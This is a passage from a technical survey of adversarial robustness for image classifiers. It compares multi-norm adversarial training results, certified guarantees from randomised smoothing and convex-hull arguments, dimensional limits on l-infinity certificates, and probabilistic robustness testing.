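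Tramèr and Boneh introduced the average and maximum strategies and found that protecting against several kinds of perturbation usually raised error by 5 to 10 points. On CIFAR-10 they used an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and an l1 radius of 2000/255, about 7.8. Two networks, each specialised for one norm, got 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attack and 66.2% under l1 attack, so a single network with no trade-off could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The maximum strategy reached 61.1% and the average strategy 59.4%. Both networks classified all the training images correctly under attack, so the errors came from failing to generalise to new images.

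They also tested l-infinity attacks together with small rotations and shifts. An l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network had a union accuracy of 8.7%, and training with the maximum strategy raised it to 65.7%. An attacker who mixed the two types, splitting the budget between them, reduced that to 56.0%. Mixing l-infinity and l1 perturbations lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh's clearest failure was on MNIST, where they trained a network against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together. The network again learned thresholds, which stopped the l-infinity attacks and masked the gradient that the other two rely on. It appeared to resist all three in training, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. They suggested training on gradient-free attacks instead, even though this takes more computation.

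Croce and Hein later compared these strategies on CIFAR-10 with the larger Wide-ResNet and the same radii as in their single-norm tests. The table includes two further methods. In Maini and colleagues' "best step" method, the attacker tries a step in each norm at every stage of PGD and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Croce and Hein's "extreme norms" method trains only on l-infinity and l1 attacks.

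| Strategy | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 45.9% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 45.7% | 925 |
| average | 45.4% | 68.0% | 55.0% | 45.1% | 2,771 |
| maximum | 48.4% | 65.3% | 50.2% | 47.4% | 2,479 |
| best step | 48.0% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 46.9% | 1,554 |
| extreme norms | 46.6% | 66.2% | 56.0% | 46.4% | 921 |

All five methods improve greatly on the best single-norm network, which had a union accuracy of 31.3%. Their union accuracies differ by little more than two points, and the method that needs the least computation is about one point behind the best. Compared with the specialised networks, the maximum strategy lost 3.6 points against l-infinity attacks, 5.6 against l2 and 11.4 against l1.

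In every row, the union accuracy is close to the l-infinity accuracy, so an image that withstands the l-infinity attack nearly always withstands the other two. With the random strategy, 80.5% of images were classified correctly without an attack, and 45.7% withstood all three attacks. If withstanding one attack made no difference to withstanding another, only about 26% would have withstood all three. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern and suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

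### Adding noise

Araujo and colleagues tried the random and maximum strategies too, with l-infinity and l2 attacks, and compared them with noise injection. They also combined l-infinity adversarial training with injected noise, which they called randomised adversarial training. The last column is again for the Carlini-Wagner attack without a size limit.

| Defence | No attack | l-infinity PGD | l2 PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
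|---|---|---|---|---|
| random norm | 80% | 40% | 55% | 0% |
| maximum | 80% | 37% | 50% | 0% |
| uniform noise only | 87% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| l-infinity training with Gaussian noise | 74% | 35% | 43% | 30% |
| l-infinity training with uniform noise | 80% | 40% | 39% | 41% |

They write that both mixed strategies beat single-norm training against both PGD attacks, but the figures don't support this. The random strategy scored 40% under l-infinity attack, below the 43% from l-infinity training alone. The maximum strategy did no better than plain l2 training against either attack.

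In the preprint, Araujo and colleagues recommended l-infinity training with uniform noise because its lowest score across the three attacks was 39%, while every network without noise scored 0% on at least one. That ranking depends on the Carlini-Wagner scores. Noise probably helps against Carlini-Wagner because the attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a fresh random vector can push the image back to the correct side. A somewhat longer perturbation might well succeed, so these scores don't show protection within any particular radius. Without the Carlini-Wagner scores, the random strategy has the higher minimum, 40%, and Araujo and colleagues rank it first in the December 2020 version.

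Adding noise to l-infinity training changed accuracy little under PGD attacks. With uniform noise, accuracy rose from 37% to 39% against l2 attacks and fell from 43% to 40% against l-infinity attacks. Gaussian noise improved accuracy against l2 attacks more, but accuracy without an attack dropped from 85% to 74%.

### Fine-tuning on the two extreme norms

The extreme-norms method leaves out l2 attacks because of a geometric result. For a flat boundary, protection against l-infinity attacks at 8/255 and l1 attacks at 12 guarantees protection against l2 attacks up to about 0.62. Croce and Hein expected something similar for neural networks, and their results support this. Their network was 66.2% accurate under l2 attack without seeing one in training, compared with 70.9% for a network trained only on l2 attacks. They also found that under the maximum strategy, the l2 attack almost never produced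 the highest loss, so the network hardly trained on it.

The method attacks each batch in one of the two norms, choosing each norm with probability equal to its recent error rate divided by the sum of both error rates. The network therefore trains more often on the attack it handles worse. This matters most when briefly retraining an existing network (fine-tuning).

Croce and Hein made an l-infinity-trained network resistant to attacks in all three norms by fine-tuning it for three epochs. The network was a very large published one, a Wide-ResNet 70-16 trained with extra data. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy under l-infinity attack from 65.6% to 54.3%, but raised it from 66.9% to 78.2% under l2 attack and from 8.1% to 58.3% under l1 attack. Its union accuracy after fine-tuning was 51.2%, a record at the time. The network had never trained on l2 attacks, yet its accuracy under them was only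 3.5 points below the 81.7% of an l2-trained network with the same architecture.

The result of fine-tuning depends on the starting network. Three epochs of the same fine-tuning gave a small undefended network a union accuracy of 29.8%, but its accuracy without an attack fell from 94.4% to 66.6%. A small l-infinity-trained network reached a union accuracy of 41.2% and kept nearly all of its accuracy without an attack. Its accuracy under l1 attack had been only 7.7% before fine-tuning, so l-infinity training seems to give a network something useful for l1 protection even when its l1 accuracy is still low.

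Fine-tuning for a new norm can also undo earlier protection. After three epochs of l1 training alone, the large network reached 70.2% accuracy under l1 attack, but its l-infinity accuracy dropped from 65.6% to 33.9%.

### Results since 2024

Recent work has raised union accuracy slightly. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) trains a network to give similar outputs under attacks in different norms. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty that discourages correlations between the network's weights, and combines this penalty with RAMP. *S2O* also compares several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes a gradient-free one.

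| Method | Union, radii 2/255, 0.5 and 12 | Union, radii 8/255, 1.5 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh's training (2019) | 56.4% | 35.6% |
| extreme norms (2022) | 55.4% | 25.5% |
| RAMP (2024) | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O (2026) | 59.9% | 37.5% |

The radii are listed in the order l-infinity, l2, l1. For the larger set, the gain over the 2019 training is about two points after seven years of work. These results aren't directly comparable with the 51.2% from 2022, which came from a far larger network with extra data and an l2 radius of 0.5. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the random strategy, drawing one norm for each batch in its multi-norm training.

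The extreme-norms method does poorly at the larger radii because an l2 radius of 1.5 is well beyond the 0.62 its geometry supports. Practically none of an l2 ball that large lies inside the cube, yet the network got 25.5% right under l2 attacks of that size without training on any.

### Attacks that training never covered

Researchers also test networks on perturbations very different from those used in training. Croce and Hein tried eight on CIFAR-10: changing a few pixels, adding a small patch or a frame, simulating fog or snow, adding striped noise, bending the image, and altering it in the representation used for JPEG compression. An attacker chose the details of each perturbation to cause an error.

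| Training | Average over eight attacks | Union of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| no defence | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| l2 | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| l1 | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| maximum | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| extreme norms | 40.4% | 15.9% |

Training on a single norm more than doubled the average accuracy, and training on several norms helped further. But an attacker who could pick the worst of the eight for each image still fooled the best network on about 84% of images.

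The averages also hide some losses. L-infinity training raised accuracy under the snow attack from 3.9% to 35.9%, but lowered it under fog from 47.3% to 36.0%. Later tests cover more kinds of perturbation. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, including recolouring, glitch effects and kaleidoscope patterns, and measures both average and union accuracy.

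## Guarantees that extend from one perturbation set to another

A certificate for one perturbation set also covers any smaller set inside it, so part of a guarantee for one norm carries over to another, wherever the adversarial examples lie.

### One ball inside another

The largest coordinate of a perturbation is never larger than its Euclidean length, so a certificate for the l-infinity cube of radius 0.031 also covers every l2 perturbation of length up to 0.031, though not every one of length up to 0.83. Araujo and colleagues write that in high dimensions a full l-infinity defence "is not guaranteed to offer any protection" against l2 attacks, which is false if taken literally.

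In the other direction, the length of a perturbation is at most √d times its largest coordinate. An l2 certificate of radius r therefore covers the cube of radius r/√d. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an l2 radius of 0.83 gives an l-infinity radius of 0.015, or a little under 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The next table gives these conversions for CIFAR-10 and adds an l1 certificate.

| Certificate | l-infinity radius it covers | l2 radius it covers | l1 radius it covers |
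|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l2, 0.83 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| l1, 12 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12 |

These numbers are the best possible without more information about the classifier. A classifier could be right everywhere inside the cube and wrong everywhere outside it, and an l2 perturbation only slightly longer than 0.031 could then fool it. The l2 guarantee rises to 1.37 if we assume that the classifier's boundary is flat and has a typical direction.

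The loss depends on how many values the attacker can change. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), attackers control only some features of their network traffic, about 15 to 27 judging by the paper's figures. An l2 certificate of 0.05 then covers l-infinity changes of 0.010 to 0.013, a loss of a factor of four or five instead of 55. This is still less than the l-infinity budget of 0.05 that the defenders wanted to cover.

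The conversion is more useful on images than the factor of √d suggests. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined randomised smoothing with adversarial training. They generated adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier, rather than the network underneath, and trained the network on noisy copies of them. Dividing the certified l2 radii by √d then gave 68.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier result in their comparison. Networks trained specifically for l-infinity certificates had reached between 50.0% and 63.6%.

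In the running example, the corners of the cube of radius 0.031 are at an l2 distance of 1.72 from its centre, so an l2 certificate of radius 1.75 covers both the whole cube and the l2 ball of radius 0.83. The best networks of Salman and colleagues had 25% certified accuracy at radius 1.75, compared with 10% for the earlier networks of Cohen and colleagues. For a quarter of the test images, a single certificate therefore rules out every attack in both balls. Covering both balls lowers certified accuracy, which is about 50% at a radius of 0.75. Larger radii also need stronger noise. Even a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies certifies only about 3.8σ, so a radius of 1.75 requires σ of at least 0.46.

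### The space between two balls

Suppose a classifier has certificates for two norms, an l1 radius of 12 and an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Croce and Hein, in their 2019 paper, worked out what this guarantees for the norms in between. With ε₁ and ε∞ for the two radii, the shortest l2 perturbation outside both balls has length

√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

On CIFAR-10 this is 0.218. The perturbation changes one colour value by just over 8 brightness steps and each of the other 3,071 by about one step. The l1 certificate alone covers l2 perturbations up to 0.217, so adding the cube gains almost nothing.

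The guarantee is much larger if the classifier is affine, meaning that its scores are weighted sums of the colour values plus constants. An affine classifier has a flat decision boundary, and a flat boundary that misses both balls also misses their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull fills in the space between the l1 ball's spikes and the cube.

The l2 radius of the hull follows from a short calculation. Let w be the weights and s the amount by which the score must change to reach the boundary. An l1 attacker does best by spending everything on the largest weight, so the l1 distance to the boundary is s/‖w‖∞. The l-infinity distance is s/‖w‖₁ and the l2 distance is s/‖w‖₂. For any weights, ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ × ‖w‖∞, so

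l2 distance ≥ √(l1 distance × l-infinity distance)

For radii of 12 and 8/255 this gives 0.61. Croce and Hein's exact formula is

ε₁ / √( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α² )

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here the ratio is 382.5, so α is 0.5 and the result is 0.614. A classifier that gives equal weight to 382 colour values, and half that weight to one more, has exactly this margin.

The hull radius doesn't depend on the dimension, while the union radius shrinks as the dimension grows. The next table shows the same two certificates at the dimensions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

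| What the l2 guarantee rests on | l2 radius, d = 3,072 | l2 radius, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity certificate alone | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l1 certificate alone | 0.217 | 0.031 |
| union of the two balls | 0.218 | 0.044 |
| convex hull | 0.614 | 0.614 |

A certificate for the hull also rules out attacks that split the budget between an l-infinity and an l1 perturbation, as in Tramèr and Boneh's tests. The combined perturbation always stays inside the hull but can fall outside both balls, so separate certificates for the two balls don't rule out such attacks.

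Many neural networks are only piecewise affine. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches state, the whole network is an affine function. The input space therefore splits into regions with flat faces, and some unit switches when the input crosses a face.

For the region around an image, Croce and Hein can calculate the l1 and l-infinity distances from the image to every face and every decision boundary. For each norm, they take the smallest of these distances and put the two results into the hull formula. This works because the region is convex, so if it contains both balls, it also contains their hull, and the decision boundary is flat throughout the region.

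Beyond a region's face, the decision boundary can turn and enter the part of the hull that lies outside both balls. If another method has shown that a network is correct on both balls, but the balls cross region faces, the only guaranteed l2 radius is the union's, 0.22. The hull radius is then only a rule of thumb, which is how Croce and Hein used it for their extreme-norms training.

### Training for the hull

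To make the regions large enough, Croce and Hein add a penalty called MMR-Universal to the training loss. The penalty depends on the distances from each training image to the nearest faces of its region and to the decision boundaries between the true label and every other label. A distance below a target γ adds 1 − distance/γ to the loss, with separate targets for the l1 and l-infinity distances. Training therefore pushes the faces and boundaries away from the image in both norms. The penalty doesn't use the l2 norm.

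The penalty covers many faces, not just the nearest. This enlarges the regions faster and also affects the neighbouring regions, which matter when a certificate has to extend past the first face. For their final results, Croce and Hein used two existing verification methods that aren't limited to a single region, rather than relying on the hull theorem. They counted an image as certified only if all three balls were free of adversarial examples.

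| Images | Radii (l-infinity, l2, l1) | No attack | Withstood attacks in all three norms | Certified in all three norms | Best certified result from other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% | 13.2% |
| German traffic signs | 4/255, 0.2, 3 | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.1, 2 | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

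On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the certified accuracy is within a point of the accuracy under attack, so the verifiers certified nearly every image that the attacks couldn't break. But the network is less accurate when there is no attack. An undefended CIFAR-10 network got 76.7% right, compared with 53.0% for this one. Another network, which combined an l-infinity penalty with adversarial training, withstood the attacks on 49.2% of the images, although the verifiers couldn't certify any image in all three norms. Users have to choose between a network that probably resists attacks on more images and one that provably resists them on fewer.

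Croce and Hein also checked where attacks on undefended networks ended up. None of the l1 perturbations lay in the l-infinity ball, and none of the l-infinity perturbations lay in the l1 ball. Araujo and colleagues made a similar observation about PGD. Despite this separation, a single network could still have certificates in both norms.

### Which noise suits which norm

Randomised smoothing gives certificates without using the network's internals, and the noise determines the shape of the certified set. Cohen and colleagues proved that with Gaussian noise, the set guaranteed by the vote shares alone is exactly an l2 ball. They suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms.

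They were right about l1. Suppose the noise is uniform in a cube, with each colour value moving by up to λ in either direction. A perturbation δ shifts this cube of noisy copies. The share of the shifted cube that lies outside the original one is

1 − (1 − |δ₁|/2λ) × … × (1 − |δ_d|/2λ)

which is at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ. The leading label can't lose more than this share of the vote. If it starts with a share p, it keeps its majority for every perturbation with an l1 norm below 2λ(p − ½).

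With this noise, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) certified 59% of CIFAR-10 images at an l1 radius of 1 and 18% at a radius of 4. The previous best method, which used Laplace noise, certified 39% and 3% at the same radii. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

They also asked which shape of noise is best for each norm. The best shape loses as little volume as possible when an attacker shifts it. This shape is called a Wulff crystal, after a physicist who studied the equilibrium shapes of crystals in 1901. For l2 attacks it is a ball, and for l1 attacks it is a cube. For l-infinity attacks it is a rhombus in two dimensions, a twelve-sided solid in three, and close to a ball in high dimensions. The proof that these shapes are optimal applies to images that the smoothed classifier only just gets right, but spherical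 noise also beat cubic noise against l-infinity attacks in their experiments.

Cube-shaped noise is therefore a poor choice against a cube-shaped perturbation set. An l-infinity attacker can shift the noise along every coordinate, and the fraction of the original cube still covered is the product of the overlaps along each one. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per colour value, a shift of only 0.001 in each of the 3,072 values leaves about 3% of the cube covered. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the certified l-infinity radius with such noise is below 2λ/d, even if the vote is unanimous. On CIFAR-10, this bound is less than a tenth of a brightness step. Gaussian noise of the same strength certifies 2.7 steps when the leading label has 99% of the vote.

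A defender can also combine two smoothed classifiers, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* does with one smoothed by Gaussian noise and one by uniform noise. If both give the same label, the combined classifier returns it with the larger of their certified radii in each norm. If one abstains, it uses the other's result, and if their labels differ, it abstains. On CIFAR-10 this raised the average certified l1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the l2 average at 0.742. But between the smaller and larger radii, only one of the two classifiers has a guarantee, so an attacker may still be able to make them disagree and force an abstention.

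Later work lets the strength of the noise vary across the image. With such noise, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) got its best l1 results from Laplace noise and its best l-infinity results from Gaussian noise.

### Why l-infinity radii shrink with dimension

Kumar and colleagues showed that no choice of noise can do much better than Gaussian noise against l-infinity attacks if each colour value gets independent noise from the same distribution. Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all d colour values and compares the sum with a threshold. If the noise in each value has standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d. An attacker who changes every value by e moves the sum by e × d, so moving it by a few standard deviations takes an e of only a few times σ/√d.

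With two labels, and a leading vote share of p, this gives

l-infinity radius ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p))

The next table compares the limit with the Gaussian certificate for σ = 0.25, in brightness steps.

| Leading vote share | CIFAR-10, Gaussian certificate | CIFAR-10, limit for any such noise | ImageNet, Gaussian certificate | ImageNet, limit for any such noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
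| 99% | 2.7 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The radii for ImageNet are a seventh of those for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet's images have 49 times as many dimensions. For common families of noise, Kumar and colleagues also derived a limit that is tighter when the vote is nearly unanimous. In their tests, the vote share depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape, so there was little sign that another shape would help by being easier for the network to handle.

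Cohen and colleagues argued that a sharper version of the same picture repeats its information across neighbouring pixels, so averaging them removes some of the noise. The classifier should therefore tolerate a σ that grows with √d, which would keep the l-infinity radius constant. Kumar and colleagues found this effect when they compared CIFAR-10 pictures at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels. But ImageNet has harder classes, and the classifier needs the finer detail to separate them. At the same σ, the vote shares on ImageNet were not substantially higher than on CIFAR-10, so the l-infinity radii dropped by nearly the full factor.

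*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. To guarantee a fixed l-infinity radius for every possible base classifier, the noise must have variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing an l2 certificate by √d gives almost the best l-infinity certificate that smoothing can provide.

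The theorem describes how the required noise grows with dimension, but its bound is too loose to rule out smoothing on CIFAR-10. For an l-infinity radius of 0.031 and a lead of 90 percentage points in the vote, the bound requires an average noise level of only about 0.02 per colour value. Gaussian smoothing needs about 1.04. The theorem therefore allows for noise about fifty times smaller, though nobody has found a method that achieves this.

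Yang and colleagues let the noise distribution change from image to image and still found an l-infinity limit of order 1/√d. Their result assumes that the certifier uses only the vote shares and that smoothing leaves distant images distinguishable. One way to avoid this limit is to collect more information about the base classifier, but an earlier method that did so ran about 100 times slower. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) cites double sampling as another attempt and adds that researchers have explored the problem far more than they have addressed it. In 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* still described the l-infinity radii as inherently small.

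*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a similar-looking limit on the certified l2 radius, equal to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius grows like σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. The limit shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as the dimension grows.

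### Certified training for several norms

The limits on vote shares don't apply to methods that analyse the network's weights. The simplest of these is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper bound for each colour value and calculates the bounds for each layer in turn. If the lower bound on the true label's score is above the upper bounds for all the other labels, no perturbation in the set can change the answer. The intervals are often much too wide, so developers train networks to keep them narrow.

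*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) extends this kind of training to l2 and l-infinity together. It starts from a method that searches for an adversarial example and propagates a small box around it, which gives tighter limits than propagating the whole perturbation set. One basic version adds the losses for the two norms, another takes the larger loss, and a third uses each norm on half of the batch.

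The full version, CURE-Scratch, also penalises differences between the certification margins in the two norms, for images that the network can already certify in one norm. It mixes in updates from ordinary training too, keeping only those that point in a similar direction to the certified updates. CURE-Finetune instead starts from a network with l-infinity certified training and needs a fifth as many epochs.

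The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, an l2 radius of 0.5 and an l1 radius of 1.

| Certified training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| l2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| sum of both losses | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| larger loss | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
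| half the batch each | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Union accuracy rose from 3.5% to 29.3%, a gain of 25.8 points. The paper's abstract presents the gain as if it were the accuracy reached. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, l-infinity training had a union accuracy of 12.9% at much smaller radii, and the version that splits the batch did best, with 23.5%.

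The single-norm rows are weaker support for the no-free-lunch argument than they appear, because they count only images that the verifier can prove are safe. An l-infinity-trained network in Croce and Hein's later tests withstood l2 attacks of the same size on 59.7% of images, while the l-infinity network here has l2 certificates for only 6.0%. The two networks differ in size and training, so the gap doesn't show exactly how many safe images the verifier fails to certify, but such images probably account for part of it.

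The 0.0% for l2 training also depends on the chosen radius. An l2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the l-infinity ball of radius 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps. The 56.5% of images with an l2 certificate at 0.5 therefore also have an l-infinity certificate at 2/255. Covering 8/255 in the same way would require an l2 radius of 1.74.

Training in both norms also helped with perturbations that neither norm describes well. For small rotations, shears, and changes in scale, contrast and brightness, the average certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.1% with l-infinity training, 12.2% with l2 training and 34.9% with training on the sum of both losses.

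Single-norm methods have continued to improve. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), methods that limit how quickly the network's output can change with its input clearly perform best at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The l-infinity row in the table uses a different kind of training, so it understates what a specialised network can achieve.

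### Certificates that cover almost no volume

Most of these guarantees cover a tiny fraction of the attacker's perturbation set by volume, but they can still be useful. Suppose an image has an l2 certificate up to 0.415, half the attacker's budget of 0.83. In 3,072 dimensions, the certified ball has 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, of the volume of the attacker's ball, so a uniform draw from the attacker's ball would practically never fall in the certified part. Yet Paiton and colleagues found that an l2 perturbation of 0.25 was enough to fool an ordinary network on 98% of images. The certificate guarantees that no perturbation of that size will work on this image, so the attacker has to find a longer one.

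If a classifier is affine, certificates for the l1 ball of radius 12 and the cube of radius 8/255 also cover the convex hull of the two sets, because a flat decision boundary that crosses the hull must also cross one of the two sets. The hull contains the whole l2 ball of radius 0.61, so that ball is protected too, even though the two sets together contain less than a millionth of its volume.

A guarantee for one perturbation set may not extend to another even when the first set contains nearly all of the second's volume. On MNIST, Jiang and colleagues used an l-infinity radius of 0.3 and an l2 radius of 1. The l-infinity cube contains all but less than 10⁻¹³ of the l2 ball's volume. Their l-infinity-trained network had l-infinity certificates for 92.1% of the images but l2 certificates for only 69.6%. So on at least 22.5% of the images, the verifier certified the cube but not the tiny part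 of the l2 ball outside it.

Some researchers nevertheless use volume to compare certificates. Eiras (2021), in *ANCER*, certifies regions stretched in directions where the classifier is more stable, and measures them by volume because they have no single radius. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also measures its irregular regions by volume. Comparing volumes makes sense when one region contains the other, because the larger one then rules out every adversarial example that the smaller one does.

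Otherwise, volume can be misleading. An ellipsoid that reaches 1.5 along half of the 3,072 axes and 0.5 along the other half has more than 10⁵⁶ times the volume of an l2 ball of radius 0.83. But a guarantee over the ball rules out every successful attack of length 0.6, while a guarantee over the ellipsoid leaves 1,536 axes along which one might work.

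## Guarantees for randomly drawn perturbations

Volume is the right measure when the perturbation really is random. A camera adds noise to every photograph without looking for the classifier's weak points, and an engineer may only need to know how often the noise causes an error. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed estimating that proportion directly. Researchers now call the proportion of correct answers probabilistic robustness. For a classifier f and an image x with label y, it is

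P( f(x + δ) = y )

where δ comes from a stated distribution, often the uniform distribution over an l-infinity or l2 ball. A verifier that looks only for the existence of an error has nothing more to report once it finds one. Probabilistic robustness still separates a classifier that fails on one draw in ten from one that fails on one draw in ten billion.

These guarantees define the threat as a perturbation drawn uniformly at random. They don't assume anything about where adversarial examples lie, so the behaviour of PGD can't refute the choice of distribution. Uniform draws may still be a poor model of a particular camera's noise.

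### Certification by sampling

To certify an image, a tester draws n random perturbations and checks the classifier's answer on each. If the error probability is p, all n answers are correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n this is about e⁻³, or 5%. So if n draws produce no error, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. With 10,000 draws the bound is 0.03%.

A short test can miss errors. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% error rate, for which 100 draws produce no errors about 37% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 draws without an error. If some draws produce errors, the tester can bound the error rate with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. Five errors in 10,000 draws, for example, give an upper bound of about 0.105%.

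None of these formulas includes the number of dimensions, so adding dimensions makes each run of the network slower but doesn't increase the number of runs. Each draw, whether it has 3,072 coordinates or 150,528, gives a single yes or no, and the only unknown is the probability of a no. The tester doesn't need to know the shape of the adversarial region or have access to the network's weights.

The draws must be independent, and the tester must decide in advance when to stop. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every batch, and stopping as soon as it looks good, makes the tester more likely to be misled by chance. Li and colleagues correct for this by either dividing the permitted error among the planned checks or using intervals that remain valid at every check. They applied the method to compilers, programs that rewrite a network to run faster and can slightly change its arithmetic.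 They ran 840 tests of whether the original and compiled networks disagreed on more than 0.1% of random perturbations around an input. The method accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

A certificate of this kind applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, and here the volume argument of Araujo and colleagues is correct as stated. Suppose 10,000 draws from the cube of radius 0.031 produce no errors. Only about 10⁻⁸¹ of the cube lies inside the l2 ball of radius 0.83, so the classifier could be wrong almost everywhere in that ball and the draws would not show it. The tester can fix this with little extra work by drawing another 10,000 perturbations from the l2 ball. If those produce no errors either, both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence.

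In practice, the error rate in the cube may already be informative about the error rate in the l2 ball. If the decision boundary is flat and has a typical direction, an error rate of 0.03% in the cube implies that the boundary is about 0.061 from the image. Only about 0.002% of draws from the l2 ball would then cross it.

These guarantees don't cover an attacker who searches for adversarial examples. About one draw in 10¹¹ from the l2 ball crosses the flat boundary at 0.1 in the earlier classifier, so that classifier would pass a test of 10,000 draws almost every time. The test would correctly bound the adversarial share of the ball at 0.03%, but a gradient attack would still fool the classifier, because a small adversarial region can be easy to find.

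Plain sampling also needs a very large number of draws when errors are very rare. A bound of 10⁻¹¹ would take about 300 billion. Webb and colleagues instead used multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each stage keeps the tenth of the samples closest to an error, eleven stages reach a probability of 10⁻¹¹. When the method finds no error, it gives only a statistical estimate that none exists. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes another method, PROVEN, which combines bounds on the network's output with concentration inequalities.

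Randomised smoothing also uses random draws, but its certificate covers every perturbation within a radius, while the sampling test covers only a fraction of them.

### Tolerating a small share of errors

If a few errors are acceptable, developers can train a classifier to that standard directly. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a tolerance ρ, such as 1%, and count an image as a failure only if more than that share of random perturbations fools the classifier. They argue that adversarial training sacrifices too much to guard against a few rare perturbations.

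They show the saving in an example with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud, and a linear classifier. The attacker's set is an l2 ball of radius ε. If the classifier must withstand every perturbation in the ball, each image has to be at least ε from the boundary. If it may fail on a share ρ, the required distance is only about

ε × Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

For a radius of 0.83 in 3,072 dimensions and a tolerance of 1%, this distance is 0.035. Suppose the clouds have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the classes are equally common, and each cloud's centre is 2 from the boundary. The classifier then misclassifies 2.3% of unperturbed images. The failure rate is 2.5% if it must classify 99% of the ball around each image correctly, and 12.1% if it must classify the whole ball correctly.

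Robey and colleagues prove that in this setting the loss of accuracy shrinks like 1/√d for any tolerance above zero, but doesn't shrink when the tolerance is exactly zero. The loss disappears because the requirement becomes so weak that withstanding 99% of the ball by volume takes a margin of only 4% of the ball's radius.

They also compare how many training examples the two goals require. For any tolerance ρ below one half, they construct a family of classifiers for which tolerant learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, while worst-case learning needs a number that grows with log₂(1/ρ). The reduction is modest at a tolerance of 1%, where the logarithm is about 7, and it applies to a family built for this comparison.

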